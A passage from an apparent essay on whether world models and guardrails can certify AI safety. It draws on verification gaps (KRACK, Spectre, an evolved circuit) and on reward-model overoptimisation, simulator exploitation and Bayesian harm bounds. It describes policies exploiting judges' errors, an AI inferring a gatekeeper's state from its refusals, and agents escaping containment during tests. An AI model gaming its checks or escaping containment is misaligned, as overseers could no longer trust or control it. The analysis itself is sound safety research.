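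Such gaps are hard to foresee. For example, the standard suggested that devices erase the key from memory after installing it, a seemingly sensible precaution. On Linux and newer Android phones, this caused a second installation to put in a key consisting entirely of zeros, which made the flaw much worse.

Vanhoef did not need superhuman insight to find the flaw. While finishing another paper, he was rereading code he had already looked at many times when he noticed the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. A far better simulator of radio signals would not have helped, because the original model left out the second installation of the key and somebody had to think of including it.

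In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how a formal proof had missed the KRACK flaw. Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, answers in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the proofs were never meant to cover this behaviour, and that careful readers could have used them to see where to look for flaws. That is a fair defence of the mathematicians, but Galois also admits that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure". People who rely on a certificate usually read the announcement, not the theorem, so they could also take a gatekeeper's certificate to cover more than it does.

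Repairing the standard took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed fixes supported only by an informal argument, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, the pair bypassed both their own fixes and the adopted one. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, and proved that certain newer fixes stop them.

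The model by Cremers and colleagues covers the handshake, the encryption, the exchange that renews the keys for broadcast messages, and a power-saving sleep mode that looks irrelevant to security but had given attackers another way in. They dropped the usual assumption that encryption is perfect and let the attacker exploit a repeated number. They blame the long delay on the design of WPA2, whose mechanisms share counters and interact in ways that are hard to predict. The whole standard runs to more than 3,000 pages.

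The new model supports both sides of the dispute. It still contains no radio physics and no account of what people use Wi-Fi for, yet it rules out a much larger class of attacks than the ones already known, as defenders of coarse models hope a simple model can. But it appeared three years after the attack, and its designers knew which mechanisms to include partly because attackers had revealed them.

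### Timing inside a processor

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw called Spectre, which affected processors in most of the world's computers. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program's own results are the same as if the early work had never been done.

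But the early work changes the contents of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and those changes remain. A program can time its own memory accesses and work out from small differences which memory the processor had accessed. It can then obtain secret data that no instruction was supposed to reveal to it.

Software proofs normally use a model that describes what each instruction does to the computer's memory and registers. The model leaves out how long each instruction takes, which is a good simplification for most purposes. But a proof that one program never reads another's data could be correct even if the first program can infer that data by measuring how long operations take. The seL4 proofs, which assume that the hardware behaves as specified, don't rule this out either.

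Unlike the householder with the blueprint, the specialists involved had, between them, all the facts they needed to predict the processor leak. Processor designers had deliberately made chips guess which instructions to run next, and security researchers had written about timing leaks since the 1990s. But different specialists knew these two facts, and the models that programmers used included neither.

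The model already predicted the program's behaviour correctly, so a better prediction would not have exposed Spectre. The model needed to include two more facts: an attacker can observe time, and the processor may run instructions that the program never reaches. Engineers can model the second fact crudely by assuming that the chip may guess wrong at every branch, without knowing how it makes its guesses. This is another use of nondeterminism, and it requires far less knowledge than the chip's designers have. It also causes false alarms, because the analysis will flag leaks that a particular chip would never produce.

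### A circuit that used disconnected cells

Nobody designed Adrian Thompson's circuit or intended it to use anything outside the chip's digital description. In 1996, Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search on a reconfigurable chip to find a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. The search could use 100 cells, each of which, in the digital description, performs a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. It began with random configurations, tested them on the real chip, and bred new ones from those that did best.

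After several thousand generations, the circuit worked. Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which mattered, and found that fewer than 40 of the 100 did. About five of these had no connected path to the output. Disabling them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse, although according to the digital description it should have made no difference. These cells were apparently affecting the others physically, for example through the shared power supply. The same configuration also performed less well on a different part of the same chip.

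*Rich domain* refers to a similar case, in which an evolutionary search that was supposed to produce a clock circuit turned its transistors into a radio. Neither search involved any understanding of physics. Each tested variations on real hardware and kept whatever scored well, so nothing favored the effects that the engineers had written down.

Thompson's result is a problem for the simplest version of the critic's position, that a certifying world model must match the capability of the AI system it checks. His search used no knowledge, so almost any model would have matched its capability, yet the digital description still missed the effect. Yudkowsky allows for this, noting that an AI system less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of a rich domain that they find difficult.

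Predicting how Thompson's circuit would behave would have required a very hard-to-build electrical model of one particular chip, including its manufacturing variations. Chip designers normally avoid needing such a model by making every cell wait for a clock signal, which gives stray electrical effects time to settle before they can change a result. The digital description of the chip is then nearly true. Thompson deliberately left the clock out. The engineers could have either built a far more detailed model or restricted the search to circuits with a clock. The restriction would have been much easier, but it would also have ruled out the compact circuit that the search found.

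### Bugs at the edge of verified code

A survey by Fonseca and colleagues (2017) is better evidence of how common such gaps are than the famous failures are, because people rarely write about proofs that caused no trouble. They examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, each running on several computers that have to stay in agreement. They found 16 bugs through testing and code review. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong answers to users.

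None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network, disk and operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that check the proofs. As with CompCert, the proofs worked as intended, but the assumptions around them failed. Most of the faulty assumptions concerned a small amount of code at the boundary, and the team wrote a testing tool that could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

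If the errors cluster at the boundary, engineers defending a system know where to look, and ordinary testing there will find most of them. But testing only finds bugs in situations that somebody thinks to test. It would not have found Spectre, for example, unless the testers had measured how long operations took.

None of these cases is an example of strong uncontainability. Other engineers understood the tricks immediately after Vanhoef and the discoverers of Spectre explained them, whereas the householder still wouldn't understand the air conditioner. A method that nobody alive can understand would be hard to find in the historical record, so the record neither supports nor refutes Yudkowsky's stronger claim. It does show that searchers much weaker than a superintelligence keep finding routes that competent people left out. In the Wi-Fi and Spectre cases, the missing piece was small and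 easy to model, so a more capable model would not have helped. The difficulty was in thinking of it, which a more capable modeller might have done. The critic's argument is therefore strongest when applied to whoever decides what goes into the model.

### The arithmetic of a mistaken model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out in 2010 what this sort of doubt does to a calculated risk. They were thinking about arguments that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth. If physicists calculate a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation itself contains a mistake may be far larger than the risk they calculated. The total is

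P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a world model has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance of harm is one in a billion if it is sound, which is the certified figure, and 10% if it isn't. The possibility that the model is unsound therefore adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which brings the total chance of harm to about a million times the certified figure. Improving the proof to lower that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

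| Probability that the model is sound | Total risk of harm |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 100 |
| 99% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 1 in 10 million |

To bring the total down to two in a billion, the engineers would need enough confidence in the model to expect to be wrong only once in 100 million cases. It's hard to see what evidence could justify that. Sixteen bugs in three carefully verified systems suggest that even 99% confidence is optimistic for a new model of anything complicated.

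The formula also shows why the AI system's capability matters. The 10% is the chance of harm when the model has a gap, and it depends on how likely the system is to act through that gap. A system that ignores the gap may act through it only by accident. If the system searches for gaps and will cause harm through any it finds, the figure could approach 100%, which would raise the total to about one in 100 even though the model and its proof are unchanged.

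Engineers can also lower that number. If a second barrier reduces the chance of harm under a faulty model from 10% to 0.1%, the total falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Becoming 99.99% sure of the model would achieve about the same, but for most real systems that is far harder. The barrier has to be independent, because a backup that relies on the same mistaken assumption will fail at the same time.

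### Adding the effect or closing the channel

Once someone has found an omitted effect, it can be added to the model. Cremers and colleagues did this for Wi-Fi and produced a better proof than anyone had before. Engineering normally improves this way when flaws do limited damage. It's a poor plan when the first failure may be catastrophic, and even the second version can be wrong, as happened with the Wi-Fi repairs.

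Closing the channel requires less knowledge. During the Wi-Fi episode, some routers could protect unpatched devices by never repeating the handshake message that led a device to reinstall its key. The routers' owners didn't have to know which devices were faulty. However, connections might fail more often when the signal was poor. Similarly, a company can defend against Spectre by running sensitive programs on a computer that no one else uses. This wastes hardware, but it also works for many timing leaks that nobody has discovered yet.

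Yudkowsky considers the same approach for AI in his entries. If designers restrict an AI system's outputs and its contact with the outside world enough, it may have so few options left that none of them is dangerous. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the best achievable probability of containment is closer to 20% or 80%, even for a sandboxed system with no rich output channels.

A channel that is meant to be closed also has to actually be closed. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had reached real systems that containment was meant to keep them out of. Dickson's question about whether the machine matches its description also applies to barriers, so someone has to keep inspecting them.

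### Proofs from the laws of physics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose a more ambitious answer in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that even a superintelligence "can't do what's provably impossible". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that he means impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI system can break. A proof that started from those laws could not leave out an effect, since every effect obeys them.

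Omohundro, answering Dickson, argues that physicists already have the laws they need. The accepted theory of particles and gravity covers everything in ordinary experience, up to energies about ten billion times those of a chemical bond. To exploit unknown physics, an AI system would have to go beyond that range, and people can calculate the energy and time required. CERN's largest accelerator goes beyond it, but is 27 kilometres around and would be hard to build in secret. Cosmic rays sometimes exceed the limit too, but an AI system would have great difficulty producing or steering anything like them.

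One objection is that nobody can calculate everyday events from the fundamental theory. Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't need to follow every particle. For example, the energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, so one can prove a permanent limit on how far the weight moves without simulating it. The same kind of reasoning bounded the Lorenz system, and it works well where a simple law limits what the specification is about.

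Critics have a better objection, which concerns the steps in between. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and fill in the gaps with measurements. An effect can obey the laws of physics and still get lost between two of these levels of description. Thompson's disconnected cells obeyed those laws but violated the digital description, which was only an approximation to the physics. Spectre and the Wi-Fi attack also obeyed the laws of physics, so a proof that the attacker couldn't violate them would not have ruled out either attack.

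Physical law also limits quantities like energy and speed, but many of the harms people care about have little to do with these quantities. Tegmark and Omohundro want to guarantee that an AI system never lies or invents biological weapons. A true message and a false one can use the same energy and travel at the same speed. To tell them apart, the gatekeeper needs information about the message's subject, so the original question of how much the model must include remains.

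The demonstration in Tegmark's talk is much more modest than the proposal. His team trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically converted the method it had learned into readable code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The result is useful, but it covers only the code and not the chip that runs it, which is where the laws of physics would come in.

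In the discussion with Dickson, Omohundro describes a narrower aim that seems more achievable. He wants to protect infrastructure by having software, hardware and communication networks refuse any request without a proof that it follows their rules. A critic had objected that no program can prove it will never trigger an unknown flaw in some distant server, because the proof would have to cover every server on the internet. Under Omohundro's plan, each server's owner removes the flaw or blocks the request, and the program only has to satisfy the rules of the systems it deals with.

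The plan therefore needs many separate models, each covering one system that its owners can inspect, instead of a single model of everything an AI system might affect. It protects only the systems that people have rebuilt this way. Another participant suggested that an AI system could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He expects the greatest danger in the years before the verified systems are in place.

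## Learned simulators: policies that exploit their model's errors

People wrote the models in the earlier cases, and each gap was something a person had left out. Engineers build a learned simulator without writing its rules, by training a neural network on records of what happened after various actions so that it can predict what will happen after new ones. Although Dalrymple and colleagues rank learned simulators lowest among world models, these simulators are appealing because they can cover things nobody knows how to put into equations, such as how sweets fall out of an open bag. But they have small errors nearly everywhere, and a policy that trains for a high score in the simulator tends to end up in the situations where those errors raise its score most.

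### Why the best-scoring plan is usually overrated

Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 plans whose real values average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learned model scores each plan, and its errors also average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The score of a randomly chosen plan would be right on average. But the planner takes the plan with the highest score, which will typically be about 4.6. Only about 2.3 of that is the plan's real value, and the rest is the model's error.

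Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. Let *X* be a plan's real value and *Z* the model's error, and assume that the two are independent, follow bell curves and average 0. A plan with the score *s* is then really worth, on average,

*s* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the example, the fraction is one half. The overestimate grows with the size of the search: about 1.1 if the planner compares ten plans, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.4 for a million. The planner doesn't need to be clever or to know that the model has errors. It only has to pick the highest number.

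Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a better plan, but in practice more searching can make the real result worse, often because the search leaves the region where the model had data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge trained on answers in which longer always meant better. The judge may rate longer answers higher without limit, and a policy trained against it will then write answers that are far too long, as they have observed.

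As with the record of the undisturbed Lorenz system, testing the model on more data of the same kind won't reveal the errors that a policy exploits. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. A policy that has searched for high scores changes the conditions in this way.

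### An agent that put out imaginary fireballs

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was combining controllers with learned models of their surroundings in 1990. The best-known demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent inside a learned copy of a video game.

The game is a scene from Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the networks formed an imaginary version of the game. An evolutionary search then adjusted a tiny controller in this imaginary game, without using the real game.

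In early runs, the controller found two tricks that don't work in Doom. It could move in a way that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did start to form, it could sometimes make the fireball disappear by moving.

To make such tricks harder, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

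| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers did slightly worse than this, although their scores in the model were almost perfect. At 0.10 the controller didn't need a trick, because the model was nearly deterministic and its monsters never shot fireballs, whatever the controller did. The fireballs were an omitted effect, like the tank's second inlet. At higher temperatures they returned and moved less predictably, so tricks that relied on the network's exact responses became unreliable.

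The best controller was trained in a model deliberately made harder to survive in than the real game, which was more useful than a closer match to reality. However, Ha and Schmidhuber found how much harder to make it by testing controllers in the real game, and nobody can do that where a failure would be a disaster. The average of 1,092 steps is not a safety guarantee either, since the standard deviation was 556 and some games must have ended early.

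The world model had about 6.1 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the controller's 1,088, yet it was still easy to exploit. A large model is therefore not necessarily a safe one. Ha and Schmidhuber also attribute the controller's success to its access to the network's internal state. A player of the real game has no equivalent access. The designers of a gatekeeper could hide its internal state from the AI system, although the system might infer some of it by making many proposals and noting which ones the gatekeeper refuses.

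### Stopping wherever the model is uncertain

Another remedy is to keep the policy away from situations where the model may be wrong. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) did this for policies that must learn from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out. Ross and Bagnell had already shown that planning directly in a model learned from such records can go arbitrarily wrong.

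MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if engineers can guarantee that the model's probability for any next event is within α of the true one. Every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the policy stays permanently and receives a heavy penalty at every step. A policy that steers toward unknown pairs therefore scores badly.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that this works for every policy. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in reality, and *J*ₚ(π) the total it can expect in the pessimistic model. The reward at each step lies between −*R* and *R*, and a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a little below 1. Let *D* measure the model's error about the starting state. Then

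*J*(π) ≥ *J*ₚ(π) − 2*RD*/(1 − γ) − 2γ*R*α/(1 − γ)².

In words, a policy's performance in reality is at least its performance in the pessimistic model, minus one allowance for the model's errors about the starting state and another for its errors in the known region. As with the limit on the Lorenz system, the proof doesn't depend on how capable the policy is.

The second allowance can be so large that the guarantee is practically useless. If *R* is 1 and γ is 0.99, the total reward must lie between −100 and 100. With α at 0.01, the allowance is 198, almost the full width of that range. Reducing it to about 2 requires an α of one in 10,000, which is close to the accuracy that the rule (1 − ε)^*n* requires over a thousand steps.

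In the experiments, Kidambi and colleagues could not guarantee any α. They trained four networks on the same records and treated a combination as unknown when the networks' predictions differed by more than a chosen threshold. This is a sensible test, but four networks with the same gap in their data can agree on a wrong answer, and the theorem does not cover that case.

The method still worked well, with the best average result in 12 of 20 cases (four simulated walking robots, with five sets of records each). The next-best method led in 5. Without the HALT state, policies often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, apparently because they had started exploiting the model. With the HALT state, a policy's score in the model never went far above its real score.

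The drawback is that the policy can't do much that the records don't cover. MOReL's policy for the four-legged "ant" robot scored 3,663 when the records came from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 when they came from random movements. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that some of this loss is unavoidable, because in the worst case no method can learn good behaviour from records that leave it out. A gatekeeper would therefore raise false alarms, and a better algorithm couldn't remove all of them.

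Researchers still use the idea. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that amounts to planning in a model of this kind, except that entering the unknown region ends the episode instead of bringing a large penalty.

### A bigger judge or a bigger policy

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the claims in the 2024 dispute. They scored a policy's answers with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. A reward model rates text instead of forecasting consequences, so it isn't a world model, but a policy can exploit its errors in the same way.

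Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human opinions would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the true measure of quality and trained much smaller reward models on them. They then optimised a policy against a small model and used the large one to measure how good the policy's answers were.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance *d*, based on how far the probabilities of the policy's answers had moved from where they started. The true score followed

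*d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *a* reflects the benefit of optimising and *b* reflects how quickly exploitation cancels it. For best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The small judge's score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who watches only that score will not notice the peak.

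| What they changed | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the judge | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | With larger judges, *b* was smaller and the true score peaked higher |
| Data for training the judge | Up to 90,000 comparisons | More data gave better true scores and less exploitation; with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were little better than chance |
| Size of the policy | 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters | The gap between the judge's score and the true score was almost the same, and the true score peaked at almost the same distance |

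Gao and colleagues did not expect the result in the last row. The judge in the main comparison had 12 million parameters, so the larger policy was 500 times its size and the smaller one was 100 times its size. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with better answers, but it didn't exploit the judge more than the smaller policy did. A second comparison, with a judge of 3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

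This is some evidence against the claim that a judge must be as capable as the policy. Improving the judge helped gradually, with no special effect when the two were the same size. But the evidence covers only two policies from the GPT-3 series, both very weak by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues say that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the judge on purpose, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which behaviour changed suddenly, in some environments, as agents became more capable, and a smooth trend among weak policies can't rule out such a change among stronger ones.

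*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and *K* is the amount of optimisation allowed. When log *M* is the smaller, only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log *M*, which improves performance by about 40%. The formula has no term for the policy's capability, so it leaves open what a much stronger policy would do.

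### A filter for spilled sweets

Robot designers already use learned world models to overrule other controllers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one such design, called a latent safety filter. A network compresses the robot's camera images into a list of numbers, the "latent" description. The world model predicts how those numbers will change after an action, and a classifier trained on labelled images recognises failures such as spilled sweets.

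The filter also has to recognise when a failure has become unavoidable. For this it learns a value *V* for each latent state *z*:

*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max over actions of the expected *V* at the next state}.

The classifier's output ℓ is negative if the robot has already failed. *V* is therefore negative if the robot has failed or if every available action leads to failure. When an action would bring *V* below a small safety margin, a backup policy takes over, much as in the aircraft designs.

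The formula averages the model's predictions, whereas a sound model would take the worst case. The formula also includes a search by the backup policy for the action with the best outcome in the world model. The policy may choose an escape that exists only in the model, and the filter will then rate a state with no real escape as safe. This error can occur even when the AI system is trustworthy, because the filter's own training selects for it.

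Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate whether each state was safe. The filter wrongly passed about 1.4% of the unsafe states and wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the safe ones. A comparison filter that knew the car's exact position did about as well overall, though it missed more of the unsafe states.

They then retrained the world model on data in which the car never turned right. The new filter flagged states as unsafe when a right turn was the only escape. This mistake was cautious only because the data left out a way to escape. If the data had left out a danger, the filter would have treated some unsafe states as safe.

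In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. The filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. Another method with a strict threshold had nearly as few accidents, at 22%, but left the task unfinished 70% of the time.

The last tests used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data included 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. A badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy.

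The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it started to intervene, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, while the motion model had no data on how they behave. They acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. Such data is easy to collect with sweets, but it can't be collected this way for failures too harmful to cause even once.

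### Filters that allow for their own errors

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses the overconfidence shown in the M&M's example. The method adds the world model's uncertainty to the state description, and the filter treats high uncertainty as a hazard to avoid, like a spill. This is close to MOReL's HALT state, except that the robot acts early to avoid the unknown region. In simulations and on a real arm, the filter detected potentially unsafe situations in advance and proposed safe actions within the training distribution.

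Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how much uncertainty is too much. This statistical method uses a separate set of examples to set a threshold that new examples of the same kind will exceed only at a chosen rate. A policy that searches for states where the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low will produce examples of a different kind, so that rate is no longer guaranteed.

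A successor, *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), adjusts the filter while the robot is running. After each step, the filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the camera. It uses recent errors to build a set of possible deviations, then assumes the worst case within that set. This brings the filter closer to Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which uses sets of outcomes. But the filter becomes more cautious only after the model has been wrong, which may be too late if the first large error causes the harm.

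### Testing robots in generated video

A world model can also check a policy before anybody uses it. Google DeepMind's robotics team built one from Veo 2, the company's video generator, and describes it in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They trained Veo further on recordings of robots so that, given a starting image and a series of arm positions, it generates what four cameras would show. The policy responds to the generated images as if they were real, and people watch the eight-second videos to judge whether the robot succeeded.

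The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would reduce success most. A new object to pick up had the largest effect, followed by a new background and then extra toys on the table. The correlation between predicted and real success under these changes was 0.86.

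To look for unsafe behaviour, the team used an image editor to add hazards to scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. Such tests would be hard to set up in reality without endangering someone, but the team staged these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved as the videos had predicted.

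These results show that the simulator can find real hazards. Certification would also require knowing how many it misses, and the team doesn't report how often a real robot did something unsafe that the simulator had not predicted. They do describe some of the simulator's faults, including objects that appear from nowhere and trouble simulating small objects that the robot touches. The simulator also can't predict harm that takes longer than eight seconds to develop.

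The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) says that video models can serve as verification tools before deployment. The measures it describes are correlations and ranking errors, which suit a company choosing the best of several policies but suit a gatekeeper less well. If a simulator predicts failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for policies whose real rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, its correlation and ranking are perfect, but a gatekeeper relying on it would certify all three at a limit of 5%.

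Errors in that direction are common. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, includes a case in which the real robot failed to lift a milk carton but the model generated a convincing lift. The paper suggests that such models reproduce the usual outcome because they see mostly successful attempts in training. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which used 240 action sequences from four policies, other models often showed failed grasps as successes, so they overrated weak policies in particular. The paper's improved model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1, measured against a conventional simulation rather than real robots.

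*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) covers only failures, which are the more relevant test for a gatekeeper. On 231 failed attempts that the model had not trained on, the released version of one model gave over-optimistic scores 71.4% of the time, and a repaired version did so 28.1% of the time. The share of over-optimistic videos fell less, from 58.0% to 45.0%. Even at the 28.1% rate, a planner that submitted ten bad plans would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one through, if the misses were independent.

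### Better models, known limits and less searching

The table compares the remedies on the 1,000 plans from the start of this section. For each remedy, it gives the model's score for the highest-scoring plan and that plan's average true value.

| Situation | Model's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plans, errors with a standard deviation of 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| The same, with errors half as large | 3.6 | 2.9 |
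| Only 10 plans to choose from | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 plans, with all the error in 100 of them | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| The same, with those 100 plans ruled out | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Making the model more accurate reduces the overestimate and improves the chosen plan, as Gao and colleagues found when they used larger judges and more data. This supports the critic's view that a better model is safer. But greater accuracy never removes the overestimate completely, and a wider search will bring some of it back.

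Searching less also reduces the overestimate, but it makes the plan worse. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping the training early. Where people can safely check real outcomes, they can instead pause periodically to retrain the judge on the policy's latest behaviour. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* such rounds raises the final true score by *bd* log *k*.

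The average squared error in the fourth row is the same as in the first, but the result is much worse because the planner almost always picks one of the 100 misjudged plans. Ruling out those plans gives the best result in the table. A modest model can therefore be a good basis for decisions if its makers know where it fails. This is the strongest support for coarse models that learned simulators provide. But it is hard to know where a model fails, because MOReL's four networks and Seo and colleagues' threshold are both estimates from data, and policy optimization can find their errors too.

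None of the policies in the robot tests had been trained to get past the filter or to score well in Veo, but the M&M's still got past the filter. If developers train policies in a simulator like Veo as well as testing them there, the policies will begin to exploit its errors, and the correlations from the earlier trials will no longer show how far to trust the simulator.

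## Probabilistic guardrails: whether a weaker AI can bound a stronger one

A guardrail that relies on a single learned model offers no protection when that model is confidently wrong. A guardrail could instead keep many theories of the world, weight them by how well they fit the evidence, and refuse an action if it has a high probability of harm under any plausible theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what such a guardrail can guarantee.

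The paper compares the theories to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the correct expert's, whereas a majority vote could be wrong. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so someone has to decide how implausible a theory must be before the guardrail can ignore it.

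### Three theories about a turbine

Suppose an AI system that runs a power station asks to restart a turbine. Harm here means a serious accident, and the guardrail has three theories about the turbine's condition.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good order | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Worn bearing | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Cracked blade | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

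The weighted average is the sum of the last column, or about 2%. The most cautious answer is 90%. If the guardrail excludes theories with weights under 5%, the most cautious remaining answer is 1%. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would allow the restart if it used the average or excluded unlikely theories, but would block it if it used the most cautious answer overall.

The hypothesis that the blade is cracked has a weight of only 2% but accounts for nine-tenths of the average risk. If the blade really is cracked, a guardrail that ignores this hypothesis will approve an action with a 90% chance of disaster. If it isn't, refusing the action is a false alarm, though an inexpensive inspection might show whether the blade is cracked.

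### What the theorems guarantee

Each theory *i* starts with a weight *p*ᵢ, its prior. Its current weight *w*ᵢ is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability, under that theory, of everything observed so far. Let *h*ᵢ be the probability of harm under theory *i*, and let the index 0 denote the true theory. The aim is an upper limit on *h*₀.

The easier case is independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same source. Take the theory *j* for which weight times probability of harm is largest. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations,

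*h*₀ ≤ *h*ⱼ.

The proof is short. As data accumulate, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. From then on,

*w*₀*h*ⱼ ≥ *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ ≥ *w*₀*h*₀,

and dividing by *w*₀ gives the result. For the turbine, *j* is the cracked blade and the limit is 90%. The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the list is countable, and that no two theories make identical predictions. It gives no figure for how many observations are enough, so the guardrail's users can't tell whether the guarantee has started to apply.

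An agent that acts on the world affects what it observes next, so its data aren't independent. The bound for this general case relies on the fact that evidence is unlikely to count heavily against the true theory. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For instance, the weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting value.

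The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose weights are low enough. Choose a cut-off α smaller than δ*p*₀, and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*h*₀ ≤ the largest *h*ᵢ among the theories kept,

at every moment and for every action the agent might propose.

Suppose the three turbine theories started with equal priors of one third. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.0167, so the cracked-blade theory stays on the list and the limit is 90%. Raising α to 0.05 removes that theory and lowers the limit to 1%, but the theorem then guarantees that limit with at most 85% confidence. A simpler bound in the paper divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ*p*₀. Here it gives 108%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

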